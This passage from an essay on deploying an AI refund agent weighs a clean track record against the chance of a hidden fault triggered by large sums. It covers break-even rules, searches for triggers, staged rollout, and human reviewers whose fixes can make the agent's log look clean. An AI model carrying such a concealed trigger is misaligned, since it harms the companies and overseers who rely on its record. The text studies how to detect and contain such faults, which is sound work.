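The study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Rats at the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumors than untreated rats, and some scientists took this as evidence of a safe threshold. But as with many clean records, the result could not rule out a small increase in risk.

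The refund agent's auditors face choices like the pathologists'. Suppose the agent opened an invoice but left no sign of having compared it with the claim. If an auditor assumes the agent did compare them, the record stays clean, and the manager, who sees only "500 refunds, no slips", never learns that the case was doubtful.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid such value judgments by hedging. They can report a range instead of a single count, repeat an analysis under several assumptions, or state a result conditionally. For the refund agent, an evaluator could report the chance of a fault for several starting probabilities instead of choosing one.

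Betz quotes Douglas's objection that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough requires another value judgment. He replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as well established as the facts everyone relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic. In the extreme case, they can say that they don't know. He cites guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends a kind of statement for each.

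Philosophers still disagree about whether scientists can avoid value judgments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to translate its findings for its audience, and Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid such judgments when they communicate results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that research involves tradeoffs that no formal method can resolve. Hedging seems to involve such a tradeoff, since a weaker claim is safer but less useful. By contrast, Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defense of Jeffrey's reply.

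Much of this dispute is about what scientists should do, and it matters less to the manager, who can't hedge and must either give the agent the large accounts or withhold them. Both choices have drawbacks. Even if Jeffrey and Betz are entirely right, someone at the company still has to make the value judgment that Rudner described.

Douglas is probably right that evaluators make too many small judgments to list them all in a report. But they can at least say what they counted as a slip, which conditions they observed and what starting probabilities they used. The manager can then check whether a different choice would have changed the decision.

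### The break-even rule

Suppose the company gains *B* when the agent handles a large refund properly and loses *L* when it slips, compared with giving the refund to a clerk who always checks. *L* is an average over all slips, including those that do no harm because the supplier's claim was honest. If the chance of a slip is *p*, the average result of using the agent is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

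This is above zero when *p* × (*B* + *L*) is less than *B*. The **break-even rule** is therefore to use the agent only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Jeffrey used the same reasoning for a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, *B* equals *L* and the limit is 50%. The chance of a soaking is 20%, which is below the limit, so the skater should go.

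If a slip on a large refund costs 9 times what the company gains from a good one, the limit is 10%. The agent's 5.3% is below that, so the manager should use it. If a slip costs 99 times the gain, the limit is 1% and the manager should not. The verdict changes when a slip costs 18 times the gain, because the odds are 18 to 1 that the agent is sound. More small refunds would not change those odds, so the verdict would be the same after 500,000 of them.

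The rule also shows when a disagreement about starting probabilities matters. A manager who gave the triggered fault a starting probability of 1% instead of 5% would end up with odds of 94 to 1 instead of 18 to 1. Both managers would use the agent if the loss from a slip were 9 times the gain, and both would refuse it at 99 times. They would disagree, and need to settle which starting probability was better, only if the loss were between 18 and 94 times the gain.

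A good search for triggers could enable the agent to pass, which more small refunds can't do. In the earlier example, one search that found no trigger cut the chance of the fault to about 0.6%, below the 1% limit. But if there was a one in five chance that the search couldn't reach the trigger, repeating it would never bring the chance of the fault below 1.1%, and the agent would still narrowly fail.

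The manager can decide separately for small and large refunds. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components that affect safety, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation. After 500 clean refunds, the chance of a slip on the next small one was about 1 in 290,000, easily low enough to justify using the agent even if a slip loses 99 times what a correct refund gains. The company can keep using the agent for small refunds while it investigates the large ones.

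*B* and *L* should measure how much the outcomes matter to the company, which may not be proportional to the amount of money gained or lost. Jeffrey noted that a person of moderate means might happily take a bet at $1 but would be unwise to take it at $1,000. Similarly, a loss that would bankrupt a small company should count as more than ten times as bad as a loss one-tenth the size.

### Does the possibility of an unseen trigger rule out every agent?

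An agent could always have a trigger that nobody has seen. If that were reason enough to refuse an agent, no company could use one for anything important.

The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does lead to this conclusion. The worst outcome of using the refund agent is a slip, and the worst outcome of using a perfect clerk is no gain. A manager who followed the rule would always choose the clerk, whether the chance of a slip was 5% or one in a billion. Jeffrey objected that this amounts to treating Nature as an opponent who always picks whatever would hurt us most. He thought such caution might sometimes be wise, but said we lack an account of when.

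A trigger is always possible, so to avoid this paralysis the manager has to estimate how probable one is. Betz treats some possibilities, such as the laws of nature changing tomorrow, as irrelevant to decisions. A fault triggered by large sums is not so remote, so the manager has to give it a starting probability based on what is known about this agent and similar ones.

Licensing authorities rely on this kind of starting probability when they license new drivers. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post about self-driving cars, points out that teenagers get a license after a very basic test because we presume they will drive about as well as other teenagers. That presumption is based on evidence from millions of young drivers. Nobody has comparable evidence about how often AI agents have triggered faults, so the manager's figure will be much less certain. A manager who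 can defend any figure from 1% to 5% could use 5% to be careful, and would then approve the agent whenever the harm from a slip was less than 18 times the gain.

A manager who refuses an agent also gives up its benefits. At a 5.3% chance of a fault, the refused agent is sound about 95% of the time. If a slip costs 9 times the gain, refusal gives up an average of nearly half of *B* on every refund. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes a related argument about self-driving cars. The cars improve as they are driven on more roads and in more kinds of weather, so keeping them off the road until they are perfect also delays the improvement. More driving helps less with a triggered fault, because developers learn about the fault only if the new driving includes the trigger.

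### Comparing the agent with a person

The clerk in these calculations never makes a mistake, but real clerks do. When the agent slips, the company still saves the clerk's time, which is worth *B*, so the slip itself costs *B* + *L*. If a clerk's slip costs the same and happens on a share *h* of large refunds, the break-even rule becomes

*p* < *h* + *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The limit rises by the clerk's own slip rate. When a slip costs 99 times the gain, the limit starts at 1%. If the clerk leaves 2% of large refunds unchecked, the limit rises to 3% and the agent still fails. If the clerk leaves 5% unchecked, it rises to 6% and the agent passes.

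Comparisons with human error rates are often unfair. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman warns against comparing new robotaxis on good roads with all human drivers, who include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Likewise, the human baseline for large refunds should be clerks' error rate on large refunds, since clerks may take more care with them.

Koopman also argues that being safer on average isn't enough. In his thought experiment, self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child hit at a school crossing by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public would reject this, and calls such patterns "risk hot spots". He proposes that a car should be no more dangerous than human drivers on average, avoid shifting risk onto any particular group, and obey the rules of the road.

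A triggered fault can concentrate failures even when the average failure rates are equal. Suppose the clerk misses 5.3% of large refunds at random, or about five in 100. Over the same 100 refunds, the agent would most likely miss none, but it has a 1 in 19 chance of missing them all. A company that could survive five losses but not a hundred has good reason to prefer the clerk.

### Raising the stakes in steps

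Companies often start a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how quickly they can expand. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car has no dangerous fault, and has no other opinion about its safety. The car has run for some time without a mishap and will now do five times as much driving. How confident can the assessor be that it will do this without a mishap too?

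Bishop and colleagues assume the worst about the other 10%. A fault that caused frequent mishaps would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden for a while longer. The worst fault is somewhere in between. In this case, it has about a 69% chance of having stayed hidden so far and, if it did, about a 16% chance of staying hidden through the next period. By Bayes' rule, the chance of no mishap is then at least

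(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69 × 0.16) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 94%.

Most of that confidence comes from the initial 90%. With an initial confidence of 92%, the result would be about 95%. Bishop and colleagues use the term **confidence horizon** for the amount of future operation that meets a chosen level of confidence. Here the horizon is five times the past operation, so a fleet of fixed size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten at the chosen level of confidence.

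The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet is growing. When a company adds cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of the time since it started. Total driving therefore reaches six times its present amount when that time is √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it is now, so a year without a mishap supports only about another year and a half. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

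The method requires past and future tasks to be of the same kind and in the same mix. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using a summer record to predict winter driving. They also note that a single mishap would destroy the confidence, since it would prove that the car had faults. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk about autonomous vehicles, draws the more skeptical conclusion that phased deployment won't work as well as people hope and that testing cars on the road without a driver is unsafe.

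The refund company could use this method to decide how many small refunds to give the agent, but not how large the refunds should be. Suppose the manager doesn't know at what refund size the agent's fault would begin, and spreads the 5.3% evenly over four bands of refund size. An agent whose fault begins in one band mishandles every refund in that band and above. The company moves up one band at a time, and a single properly handled refund clears a band. A mishandled refund in the lowest band costs 9 times the gain, and this ratio grows tenfold with each higher band because the refunds are larger but the clerk's time costs about the same.

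| Next band | Chance of a slip if all lower bands were clean | Break-even limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 1.3% | 10% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 1.4% | 0.11% |
| Above $1 million | 1.4% | 0.011% |

Each clean band makes it less likely that the agent has a fault at all, but the chance of a slip in the next band doesn't fall. The acceptable chance of a slip shrinks as the stakes rise, so the agent meets the limit in the lowest band and exceeds it in all the others. Because higher stakes themselves trigger the fault, a clean record in lower bands doesn't justify moving the agent up to the next one.

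Raising the stakes in steps is still better than raising them all at once, since a fault that begins at $5,000 will show up before it can cost $1 million. Raising them in steps works better when behavior changes gradually, as with the models that grew more cautious as sums of money rose, because a manager can notice the change early.

### Capping the loss

A company can often limit its losses, unlike the skater in Jeffrey's example, who can't arrange to fall in only part way if the ice breaks. The company could have the agent process a $150,000 claim as usual but hold the payment until a person approves it. This would expose the agent to its trigger while protecting the company from most of the loss.

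Suppose the agent saves $100 on each large refund and a slip costs $10,000. The limit is then $100/$10,000, or 1%, and the agent fails at 5.3%. If a reviewer catches nine slips in ten before the money leaves, the average cost of a slip drops to $1,000. If each review costs $40, the saving drops to $60 per refund and the limit rises to 6%, so the agent passes. At $50 per review, the limit would be 5% and the agent would fail again. The reviewer must catch nine in ten slips on large claims specifically, since a rate measured on small claims may not hold for large ones.

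The refund company has to record what the agent would have done without the reviewer. If it logs only final payments, each mistake that the reviewer corrects will look like a success for the agent, and the company might then remove the reviewer because of a clean record that the reviewer produced. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same problem for monitors that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary.

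Discovering a fault quickly also limits the loss, even when nobody can recover the first payment. Suppose the company plans to have the agent handle 100 large refunds, each mistake costs 99 times what a correctly handled refund gains, and a faulty agent mishandles every one. The table shows how the limit depends on when the company discovers the fault and stops.

| The company discovers the fault after | Highest acceptable chance of a fault |
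|---|---|
| 1 refund | 50% |
| 10 refunds | 9% |
| All 100 refunds | 1% |

At 5.3%, the agent falls short of the standard for use if nobody checks its work until the end, but meets it if auditors review its work after every ten refunds. The first slip reveals the fault, so the company can weigh the loss from that slip against the gain from all 100 refunds if the agent is sound. An agent that slipped on only some large refunds would take longer to catch, and the limits would be different.

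These measures work because the company can survive the first mistake. For what Carlsmith calls dangerous inputs, the first mistake could be an irreversible disaster, so there may be no later tasks to make up for it. If a mistake would do a million times as much harm as a success would do good, the chance of a mistake must be below one in a million. The manager would need far stronger evidence of that than a clean record or the searches described earlier could provide.
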